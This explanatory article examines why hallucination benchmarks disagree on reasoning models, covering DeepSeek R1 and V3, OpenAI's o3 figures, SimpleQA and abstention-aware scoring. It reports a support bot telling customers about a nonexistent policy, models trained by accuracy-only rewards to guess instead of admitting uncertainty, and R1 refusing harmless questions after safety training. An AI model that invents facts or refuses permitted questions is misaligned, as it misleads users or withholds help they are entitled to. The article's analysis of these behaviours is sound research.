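# How hallucination benchmarks disagree about whether reasoning models are worse

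## What hallucination and reasoning models are, and how the dispute began

A language model hallucinates when it generates content that lacks support, such as an invented court case or a detail missing from the article it was meant to summarise. Hallucination benchmarks are standard sets of tasks that measure how often this happens, so that people can compare models. Since early 2025, these benchmarks have given conflicting results for reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Reasoning models do much worse than ordinary chat models on some tests and better on others. In one well-known case, tests gave opposite results for the same two models.

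The Chinese company DeepSeek released the chat model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 the following month. Vectara, which builds AI tools for businesses, had both models summarise the same articles. Its *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reports a hallucination rate of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reports that R1 did better than V3 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, with 30.1% correct against 24.9%, but worse on its Chinese counterpart, with 63.7% against 68.0%. These results can all be correct, because summarising an article and answering a factual question are different tasks with different standards of support.

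### Unsupported by what?

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, defines hallucination as generated content that lacks support under the task's stated frame of reference. That frame is the world for a quiz and the text given to the model for a summary. Factuality is whether a statement is true of the world, and source faithfulness is whether the supplied text supports it, even if the statement is false.

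Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* shows that a true statement can be unfaithful to its source. The source text in its example mentions the 2011 film *Rio* and gives the release date of its sequel, *Rio 2*, as 11 April 2014. R1's summary correctly called *Rio* an animated film, but nothing in the source supports this, so it counts as a hallucination on a test of source faithfulness. If the source had misprinted the year as 2015, the sentence "*Rio 2* came out in 2015" would be false but faithful, and a summary that gave the correct year would count as a hallucination.

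OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as a model confidently generating an answer that isn't true. By that definition, "animated" is not a hallucination. A fair amount of the argument over R1 comes from this difference in definitions. The wider definition is more useful here because it is the only one that covers both Vectara's test and DeepSeek's.

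Missing evidence also means different things in the two settings. A claim in a summary counts as a hallucination if the source does not support it. But a claim may still be true if a web search finds no evidence for it, and Yu and colleagues would label it unknown. They also distinguish hallucination from deception, which requires evidence of goal-directed concealment. A false answer is not such evidence, however often a model repeats it. Researchers use "faithfulness" in another sense when they ask whether a model's displayed reasoning reflects what actually determined its answer. A model can be unfaithful in this sense even if it gets every fact right.

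### How developers make a reasoning model

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes on the way to an answer. For some years people got chains of thought by using prompts such as "Let's think step by step". In this dispute, a reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, without a special prompt. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, started the trend toward such models.

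Developers first train a base model to predict text. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words) for this step. Later training is called post-training and takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, which receive scores called rewards, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

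For reasoning models the reward is often one that a simple program can check. DeepSeek's program compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, and ran the model's code against test cases. A smaller formatting rule required the model to put its reasoning between set markers. For each question the model wrote a group of 16 responses, and the training algorithm computed for each response $i$ an "advantage" from its reward $r_i$:

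$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If 4 of the 16 responses are right and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 get 0 (ignoring the formatting rule), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A response of "I don't know" would also get −0.58, so this rule rewards it no more than a wrong answer. That does little harm in mathematics practice, but the calculation doesn't show whether the habit of not saying "I don't know" carries over to questions about people and dates.

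DeepSeek first applied this kind of reinforcement learning directly to the V3 base model, with no fine-tuning beforehand. The result, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, but its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. R1 itself came out of a longer process that alternated the two forms of post-training. The later journal version of the paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gives the SimpleQA score at every stage:

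| Model | Post-training | SimpleQA, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the V3 base model | 30.3 |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable chains of thought | 17.8 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning, mainly on reasoning tasks | 28.2 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on reasoning and non-reasoning examples | 24.9 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and, late on, rewards for what people prefer | 30.1 |

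All five models derive from the same base model and write chains of thought, yet their scores differ by as much as 12.5 points, more than twice the gap between R1 and V3. Models that share the label "reasoning model" can evidently differ a lot in how well they recall facts.

Vectara called V3 the predecessor of R1, which is true of the release dates but misleading about the training. The V3 that people chat with was made from the same base model as R1, with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), an internal R1 model generated the raw material for V3's reasoning examples, which the developers then steered towards shorter and tidier answers. R1's fine-tuning in turn reused some of V3's non-reasoning examples. When one model does worse than the other, the cause could be the long chain of thought or any other difference in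 their post-training.

The V3 base model would make a cleaner comparison, but researchers have mostly had to do without it. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, prefer to compare each reasoning model with the model it started from. For R1 they used the chat version of V3 instead, because the base model was too expensive to run and no company offered access to it. They also point out that R1's training recipe is one of three in common use. Some developers skip the fine-tuning, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. Others skip the reinforcement learning and fine-tune a smaller model on chains of thought from a stronger one, which is called distillation.

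### Why most tests need a judge

Measuring hallucination requires a way to grade each output. *HalluLens* (2025), a paper on hallucination benchmarks, describes SimpleQA as a set of 4,326 questions, with each response graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Few people would want to grade that many responses by hand for every new model. A program can search each response for the exact wording of the reference answer, but this method can mark correct answers wrong. Yao and colleagues cite a question from TriviaQA, an older quiz set, about which country the Malaysian town of Limbang splits in two. The reference answer is "Abode of Peace", an alias of Brunei, so a model that answers "Brunei" would get no credit.

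Most benchmarks therefore use a judge, an automatic grader that is itself a model. It may be a large language model with grading instructions (Yao and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B) or a small classifier built only for grading. A judge is even more necessary for summaries than for quiz answers, because a summary has no reference answer to match. The judge has to check whether the source supports the summary.

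The choice of judge can change the result. In its first report on R1, Vectara graded the summaries with its own classifier and again with pairs of large language models. By both methods, R1 hallucinated more than V3. But when Vectara compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, in the same way, o1's hallucination rate was higher than GPT-4o's under the classifier and lower under the language models. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning models in general hallucinate more.

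### How the dispute became public

The wider public heard about this through OpenAI, which released two new reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, on 16 April 2025. In the accompanying system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that o3 hallucinated more than the older o1 on PersonQA, its in-house set of questions about people, at a rate of 33% against 16%. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly, since small models know less. About o3, it observed only that the model makes more claims overall, and so gets more right and more wrong, and it said the cause needed more research.

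The system card compares only reasoning models. It shows a new one doing worse than an old one, but not how either compares with a chat model. TechSpot, relaying a TechCrunch story, reported that o3 and o4-mini also hallucinated more than GPT-4o, a chat model. The OECD, in *OpenAI's New ChatGPT Models Show Elevated Hallucination Risks* (2025), logged the coverage as an AI "hazard", meaning that harm was plausible but nobody had reported any. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) found the PersonQA change interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines, and said that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test.

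On 5 May the New York Times published *A.I. Hallucinations Are Getting Worse* by Metz and Weise (2025), which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025). The reporters wrote that the newest reasoning systems were producing more errors, and that it was not entirely clear why. They opened with a support bot at Cursor, a maker of programming tools, that had told customers about a nonexistent policy, though they did not identify the bot as a reasoning system. As evidence, they combined OpenAI's two question tests with Vectara's summaries, and so treated wrong facts and unsupported additions as one trend. The most striking number, a hallucination rate of 79%, came from o4-mini, a small model, on SimpleQA, whose makers had picked questions that tripped up GPT-4. That rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a person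 using a chatbot would encounter an invented fact.

The same report gave the main explanations that are still debated. Laura Perez-Beltrachini of the University of Edinburgh suggested that systems trained heavily on one task start to forget others. The reporters added that a model working step by step can make a mistake at each step, so errors accumulate. The report offered no experiment to support either idea. Gaby Raila, an OpenAI spokesperson, denied that hallucinations are inherently more common in reasoning models but conceded that o3 and o4-mini had higher rates.

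The following month, in Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), a critic named Sanders disputed the New York Times' claim that smarter models hallucinate more, but also said that o3 would hallucinate more because it takes "more swings at the plate". This is close to OpenAI's own observation about o3. A model that attempts more questions can give more right answers and more wrong ones, so whether it has become worse depends on how heavily wrong answers count against it. By September, OpenAI had reported that its next main model, GPT-5, hallucinated significantly less.

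Four kinds of measurement recur in the dispute. Closed-book tests count a model's wrong answers to short factual questions when it has no documents or search engine. Abstention measures record whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the information or when the question has no correct answer. Summary tests count the model's summaries that contain something the source text does not support. Long-answer tests break several paragraphs of a model's free writing into separate claims and check each against evidence.

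## Answering factual questions from memory

Closed-book tests are the simplest of the four. A model that doesn't answer a question correctly has either given a false answer or declined to answer, and only the false answer is a hallucination. Several of the best-known results include only the share of correct answers, but people on both sides have read them as hallucination rates.

### SimpleQA and its relatives

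Almost everyone cites the SimpleQA test, and *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI made it. Human trainers wrote questions with one short answer that will not change, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). For each question, the trainer looked at four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one response was wrong. A second trainer then answered the question independently, and OpenAI dropped it if the two answers disagreed.

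Choosing questions this way might have biased the test against models closely related to GPT-4, but Anthropic's Claude models also scored low, so the questions are probably hard for language models in general.

The judge, a prompted ChatGPT model, gives each response one of three grades. A response is "correct" if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is "incorrect" if anything in it contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. If a model names Wout Weghorst but adds that it thinks van Dijk scored too, though it isn't sure, the judge grades the response "incorrect". "Not attempted" covers responses that neither give the full answer nor contradict it, including "I don't know". Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with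 the judge on two.

Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions had a real flaw, such as two defensible answers, after a third trainer answered 1,000 of them. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google reviewed the set again and found wrong labels, an uneven mix of topics and near-duplicate questions. They published a cleaned version with 1,000 questions, *SimpleQA Verified*.

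*Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same three grades. A language model drafted its questions from encyclopedia text and similar sources. The researchers threw out any that four strong models all got right and had people check the rest. About 3,000 of the original 10,000 questions remained, on topics from Chinese culture to engineering.

TriviaQA is older and easier. Each question originally came with a Wikipedia passage, which researchers leave out to test memory. Wei and colleagues call it saturated, meaning that the best models' scores are too high to distinguish between them, but it still separates smaller models. PersonQA is OpenAI's in-house set of questions based on publicly available facts about people, and outsiders cannot check the results.

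### OpenAI's reasoning models and its chat models

Late in 2024, these tests made reasoning models look better than chat models. Wei and colleagues ran SimpleQA on o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's first reasoning models, and on the chat models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. He and colleagues ran the same four on the Chinese questions. The figures are percentages of all questions:

| Model | SimpleQA: right | Wrong | Not attempted | Chinese SimpleQA: right | Wrong | Not attempted |
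|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (chat) | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 59.3 | 39.3 | 1.4 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 63.8 | 24.0 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini (chat) | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 37.6 | 61.5 | 0.9 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 39.5 | 39.9 | 20.6 |

In both languages, each reasoning model gave far fewer wrong answers than its chat counterpart, mostly because it abstained more often. On SimpleQA, o1-mini got slightly fewer questions right than GPT-4o-mini, so it looks a little worse on accuracy alone. But it declined to answer more than a quarter of the questions, and its share of wrong answers was 27 points lower. Neither paper establishes that the paired models share a base model, so the table shows which products made more false statements but doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

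The figures behind the headlines of April 2025 come from OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, which gives an accuracy and a hallucination rate for each model. The rows marked "remainder" are what is left after subtracting both from 100%:

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA: accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA: hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| SimpleQA: remainder | 9% | 0% | 1% |
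| PersonQA: accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA: hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| PersonQA: remainder | 37% | 8% | 16% |

Accuracy and hallucination both rose from o1 to o3 on both tests. For every 100 PersonQA questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. On SimpleQA, it gave 2 more right and 7 more wrong. This fits OpenAI's remark that o3 makes more claims overall, though more of the additional claims were wrong than right. The blog post *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?* makes the same point about OpenAI's figures. It adds that GPT-4o also seldom declines to answer, which is one reason its author doubts that reasoning is the cause.

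OpenAI's remark about more claims can't explain o4-mini's results, because that model got fewer questions right and more wrong than o1 on both tests. OpenAI's other explanation, that small models know less about the world, must account for most of the difference.

These calculations assume that both of OpenAI's percentages are shares of all questions, which the system card does not state. OpenAI can't have calculated the accuracy figures from attempted answers alone, although the card describes the tests as measuring accuracy that way, because right and wrong answers would then add up to 100%, and for o1 on PersonQA they add up to 63%. The hallucination rate alone may leave out declined questions. In that case, o1 declined about 44% of the PersonQA questions and o3 about 12%, instead of 37% and 8%. Either way, o1 declined much more often.

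The earlier SimpleQA results include chat models that the system card leaves out. GPT-4o-mini, the small chat model, was wrong on 90.5% of the questions, compared with 79% for o4-mini, the figure the New York Times emphasized. GPT-4o was wrong on 60.8%, compared with 51% for o3. The figures come from two OpenAI publications several months apart, and slightly different versions of the judge or the models could shift them a little, though probably not by ten points. So on SimpleQA, o3 made more false statements than o1 and fewer than GPT-4o. Press reports that o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than GPT-4o must be based on some other test, presumably PersonQA.

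### DeepSeek's lower score in Chinese

DeepSeek reported only the share of SimpleQA questions that each model answered correctly, which was 30.1% for R1 and 24.9% for V3. R1 was therefore wrong on at most 69.9% of the questions and V3 on at most 75.1%, but some of those may be questions the model declined to answer. If V3 declined many more questions than R1, it could have made fewer false statements despite its lower score.

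R1 scored 63.7% on Chinese SimpleQA, 4.3 points below V3, but the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that R1 hallucinated more. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes it to R1's tendency to refuse certain queries after reinforcement learning for safety, and says R1 could have scored over 70% without that training. For the safety training, DeepSeek built a reward model from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. A model trained this way may learn to refuse a harmless question that resembles a sensitive one. SimpleQA's rules would grade such a refusal as "not attempted", since it doesn't contradict the reference answer.

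If DeepSeek is right, refusals lowered R1's score by more than 6.3 points. At most 30.0% of R1's responses could then be wrong answers, compared with at most 32.0% of V3's. R1 may well have made fewer false statements than V3, even though it scored lower on the test.

A model can give both more correct answers and more wrong answers than another if it declines fewer questions. He and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 59.3% of the questions correctly and 39.3% incorrectly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 46.2% correctly and 26.4% incorrectly, and declined more than a quarter.

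DeepSeek's explanation is plausible but hard to check. The company did not say how many questions R1 refused or which ones, and it gave no exact score for a version without safety training. A later version of the paper keeps both scores but omits the explanation from the matching passage.

### Twelve pairs graded on accuracy

R1 and V3 are only one pair. Yao and colleagues compared twelve reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts in May 2025, on all of SimpleQA and on 17,944 questions from TriviaQA. Their judge used OpenAI's grading instructions for both tests. They sorted the pairs by the three training recipes: both stages, reinforcement learning alone, or fine-tuning alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the counterpart's score before the arrow and the reasoning model's after it:

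| Counterpart → reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning** | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| **Reinforcement learning only** | | |
| MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
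| Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| **Fine-tuning only** | | |
| Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
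| Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

R1's lead over V3 on SimpleQA is 4.7 points here and was 5.2 in DeepSeek's own test, so the result holds with a different judge. All four models with both stages of post-training beat their counterparts on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA, but the three other than R1 gained a point or less on SimpleQA. The smallest gain, 0.6 points, is 26 questions in a set where well over a hundred are probably flawed. The TriviaQA gains, between 2.2 and 4.0 points on four times as many questions, are better evidence.

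Of the other eight models, six scored lower than their counterparts on SimpleQA and six on TriviaQA, and the average of the two scores fell for all eight. At least one known model outside the table is an exception: R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, scored as well on SimpleQA as R1 did. Some of the drops may have little to do with reasoning. Many of the counterparts are base models, and He and colleagues found that post-training usually lowers a model's score on Chinese SimpleQA even when it isn't meant to teach reasoning.

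Yao and colleagues conclude from these scores that models with both stages tend to be less prone to hallucination than models with only one. The scores don't justify this conclusion because the results tables report only accuracy. Although the grading instructions include a "not attempted" grade, the tables don't distinguish questions a model declined to answer from those it answered incorrectly.

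OpenAI's figures show that inferring hallucination from accuracy can mislead in either direction. On SimpleQA, o1-mini was slightly less accurate than GPT-4o-mini but gave far fewer wrong answers, while o3 was more accurate than o1 but gave more wrong answers. The twelve pairs don't rule out either pattern. R1 scored higher than V3 but might also have made more false statements, and some of the distilled models might have lost accuracy by becoming more cautious.

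A model can also fail without giving any answer. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples of hallucination, DeepMath-Zero was asked what a character says in the television series *House of the Dragon*. It wrote a false quotation in its chain of thought, repeated it over and over, and never produced a final answer. The quotation is a hallucination if one counts the chain of thought, but a user who reads only the final answer would have seen nothing false.

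The judge found repetitive loops of this general kind in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's failed responses on SimpleQA, compared with 5.6% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. Some of the steepest falls in the table, such as MiMo-7B-RL-Zero's 30-point drop on TriviaQA, may come partly from models getting stuck in loops. The table supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion. It shows that R1 and the three other models with both stages answer correctly more often than their counterparts, and that most of the rest do so less often.

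### Misconceptions and ready-made answers

In the same month, Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, came to the opposite conclusion about R1. They wrote that training for reasoning significantly increases hallucination, and they based this on three other tests. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat things many people wrongly believe. HalluQA is a Chinese test of 450 questions that they graded in much the same way. HaluEval-QA has 10,000 items, each a question with two candidate answers, and the model has to pick the correct one. For the first two, the scores below are the percentage of answers that a judge model considered truthful, and for HaluEval-QA the percentage of correct choices:

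| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 | 36.7 | 12.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8.8 | 14.6 | 4.6 |

R1 did worse than V3 on all three tests, by 8 points on TruthfulQA and HalluQA and by almost 19 on HaluEval-QA. The two distilled models fell even further below the chat models Li and Ng paired them with. But o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three. Li and Ng include o1 and GPT-4o in their full results but not in the chart that supports their claim. That chart covers six pairs built on DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models. With o1 and GPT-4o added, the results are evidence about particular models, including R1 and its distilled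 versions, and much weaker evidence about reasoning models as a group.

R1's results here don't have to conflict with its lead on SimpleQA. SimpleQA questions are hard because the facts are obscure, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010, and few people hold mistaken beliefs about them. TruthfulQA covers familiar subjects on which the popular answer is false, so a model could easily know more obscure facts than another and still repeat more myths. The grading also differs. SimpleQA's judge compares each response with a reference answer, whereas Li and Ng graded TruthfulQA responses with a version of GPT-3, a much older model, fine-tuned to predict whether an answer is truthful.

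HaluEval-QA differs even more from SimpleQA, because the model doesn't have to recall anything. It sees a right answer and a wrong one and has to tell which is which. Random guessing would score about 50%, and R1 scored 51.8%. It is hard to believe that a model that answers 79% of TriviaQA's questions from memory has almost no ability to choose between two answers.

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's 11.6% is stranger, since a model that knew nothing should score higher. Either these models systematically prefer the false answer, or many of their responses failed for some other reason. The prompt required the final answer between set markers, so a model that broke off early or ignored the format may have been marked wrong even if it had worked out the right answer. The Qwen and Llama chat models also scored below 50%, which suggests that the set-up is part of the problem. The HaluEval-QA column is therefore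 weak evidence that R1 makes more false statements. The lower scores on TruthfulQA and HalluQA are better evidence, because the model writes its own answers on those benchmarks.

To find out how R1 went wrong, Li and Ng read its responses to 200 HaluEval-QA items that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. The most common cause was mistaken steps in the chain of thought, and the next most common was sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer. In other cases, R1 reached reasoning that could have led to the right answer, but then continued and abandoned it. Because the sample excludes items that only R1 got right, it shows ways that long reasoning can produce a wrong answer but not how often it corrects one.

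The two studies of May 2025 largely agree on distilled models. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for instance, did worse than its counterpart on all five tests, although Yao and colleagues compared it with a base model and Li and Ng compared it with a chat model. The studies disagree mainly about R1 itself, and neither counted how often R1 and V3 declined to answer.

### Later versions of R1 and V3

The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) does give that count, for later versions of the two models. Its questions are about obscure facts but easier overall than SimpleQA's, and a judge model graded the answers under SimpleQA's rules. The figures are averages over four runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign:

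| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (chat) | 75.0% ± 5.3 | 22.4% ± 5.3 | 2.6% ± 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (reasoning) | 73.7% ± 6.1 | 25.0% ± 4.9 | 1.3% ± 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 67.9% ± 4.9 | 32.1% ± 4.9 | 0.0% ± 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 71.2% ± 3.2 | 28.8% ± 3.2 | 0.0% ± 0.0 |

These models tried nearly every question, so accuracy is a good guide here to how many false answers they gave. R1-0528 gave slightly more wrong answers than V3-0324, and V3.1 gave slightly fewer with reasoning on than off. Both gaps are smaller than the variation between runs, so any effect of reasoning on how often these models state false facts from memory was too small for this test to detect.

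## How counting "I don't know" changes the verdict

The FlagEval comparison was unusually simple because the models hardly ever declined to answer. When one model declines far more often than another, the choice of formula can reverse their ranking, and several of the formulas in use are called "hallucination rate".

### Five measures of the same answers

Suppose a judge sorts a model's responses into $c$ correct, $p$ partly correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ abstentions. (SimpleQA has no "partly correct" grade, so $p$ is zero there.) Suppose also that a chat model and a reasoning model are tested on the same 100 questions. The chat model gets 30 right and 30 wrong and abstains on 40. The reasoning model gets 45 right and 40 wrong and abstains on 15. In the last two rows, a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses $L$ points.

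| Measure | Formula | Chat model | Reasoning model | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $\frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$ | 30% | 45% | Reasoning |
| Overall error rate | $\frac{i}{c+p+i+a}$ | 30% | 40% | Chat |
| Attempted error rate | $\frac{i}{c+p+i}$ | 50% | 47% | Reasoning |
| Non-correct error rate | $\frac{i}{p+i+a}$ | 43% | 73% | Chat |
| Penalised score, $L=1$ | $100\cdot\frac{c-Li}{c+p+i+a}$ | 0 | +5 | Reasoning |
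| Penalised score, $L=3$ | same | −60 | −75 | Chat |

The overall error rate is the share of all questions that the model answers falsely. The attempted error rate is the share of the model's answers that are false, leaving out questions it didn't try to answer. The non-correct error rate covers only the questions the model didn't get right, and is the share of those where it gave a false answer instead of saying "I don't know."

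The non-correct error rate can rise when a model learns more. If the chat model learned the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, it would get 50 right, get 30 wrong and abstain on 20. Its non-correct error rate would rise from 43% to 60%, even though it made no new false statements. The attempted error rate has a different flaw, since a model that answers one question correctly and declines the other 99 scores 0%.

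Which model scores higher depends on the penalty $L$. The reasoning model scores $45-40L$ and the chat model scores $30-30L$. These are equal when $10L = 15$, so the chat model scores higher once $L$ exceeds 1.5.

A penalty is also a statement about how confident a model should be before it answers. If a model has probability $q$ of being right, answering earns $q-(1-q)L$ points on average and abstaining earns zero, so answering pays only when

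$$q > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

For a penalty of 1.5, the required confidence is 60%. The same number comes directly from the counts: the reasoning model gave 25 more answers than the chat model, with 15 more right and 10 more wrong, so 60% of the additional answers were right. Someone who wants an answer only when it is more than 60% likely to be right should prefer the chat model, and someone who accepts a lower threshold should prefer the reasoning model.

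The same arithmetic works on OpenAI's April 2025 figures for o3 and o1, if both of the company's percentages are shares of all questions. o3 scores higher than o1 on PersonQA only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 0.71 points, and on SimpleQA only if it is less than 0.29. With a one-point penalty, o1 scores higher on both tests, 31 to 26 on PersonQA and 3 to −2 on SimpleQA.

Penalizing wrong answers, however, helps the early reasoning models against their chat counterparts. On SimpleQA, o1-preview gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than GPT-4o, so it scores higher whatever the penalty. GPT-4o-mini scores higher than o1-mini only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a fiftieth of a point. Penalizing errors therefore makes o3 look worse than its predecessor without making reasoning models in general look worse than chat models.

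### Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

In September 2025, three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech argued in a preprint that the usual way of grading models encourages them to hallucinate, which makes this more than a problem of measurement. They imagine a Model A that admits when it is unsure and never hallucinates, and a Model B that is the same except that it always guesses. Model B scores higher on any test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. For example, a guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none.

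Whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, at least one has some chance of being right, so giving that answer has an expected score above zero. Abstaining always scores zero, so it is never the best choice under this kind of grading.

The preprint reviews ten benchmarks prominent on popular leaderboards, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software). Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has language models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so "I don't know" may score lower than a made-up answer.

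The proposed remedy is to choose a required confidence $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. Putting this penalty into the earlier formula gives

$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \iff q > t,$$

so answering pays exactly when the model is more than $t$ confident. A required confidence of 50% means a penalty of 1, 75% means 3 and 90% means 9. (The preprint prints 2 for the 75% case, which is a slip.) Several human exams have used the same idea, among them India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT.

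"Why Language Models Hallucinate" acknowledges that penalties for wrong answers are old. It suggests stating the penalty in the question itself, where the model can read it, and doing this in the mainstream benchmarks instead of in separate hallucination tests. A model could then guess when wrong answers aren't penalized and hold back when they are.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature* the following April, calls such questions "open rubric" and adds an experiment. The researchers tested four leading reasoning models with and without a simple method for reducing hallucination. Each model answers a SimpleQA question twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows the results without and then with this method, for questions that don't include scoring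 rules. The share of wrong answers can be calculated from the other two columns, because a score that deducts one point for each wrong answer equals accuracy minus the overall error rate.

| Model | Accuracy, % | Overall error rate, % | Penalised score, $L=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 2 → 21 |
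| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 7 → 14 |

The method removed at least a third of each model's wrong answers, and about two thirds for three of the models. It also lowered accuracy every time, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method improved the score at every penalty tried. This included a penalty of zero, where the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

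The mathematics is hard to dispute, but the causal explanation is less certain. Kalai and colleagues say that developers effectively optimise benchmark scores when they select data and training methods. This is plausible, but their experiment shows only which choices accuracy scoring would discourage, not which ones any developer actually rejected. OpenAI itself released a model in 2025 that declines about half of SimpleQA's questions, even though nearly all the main leaderboards still gave no credit for declining.

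The argument also applies to every language model, not just reasoning models, and the preprint states that neither search nor reasoning removes the incentive to guess. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) tries to link the argument to reasoning models by pointing out that developers also use right-or-wrong benchmarks as rewards in reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, any response without the matching number gets no reward, so training favours producing some number. The paper argues that this tendency carries over to tasks where declining would be correct. DeepSeek's reward for R1 had the same feature.

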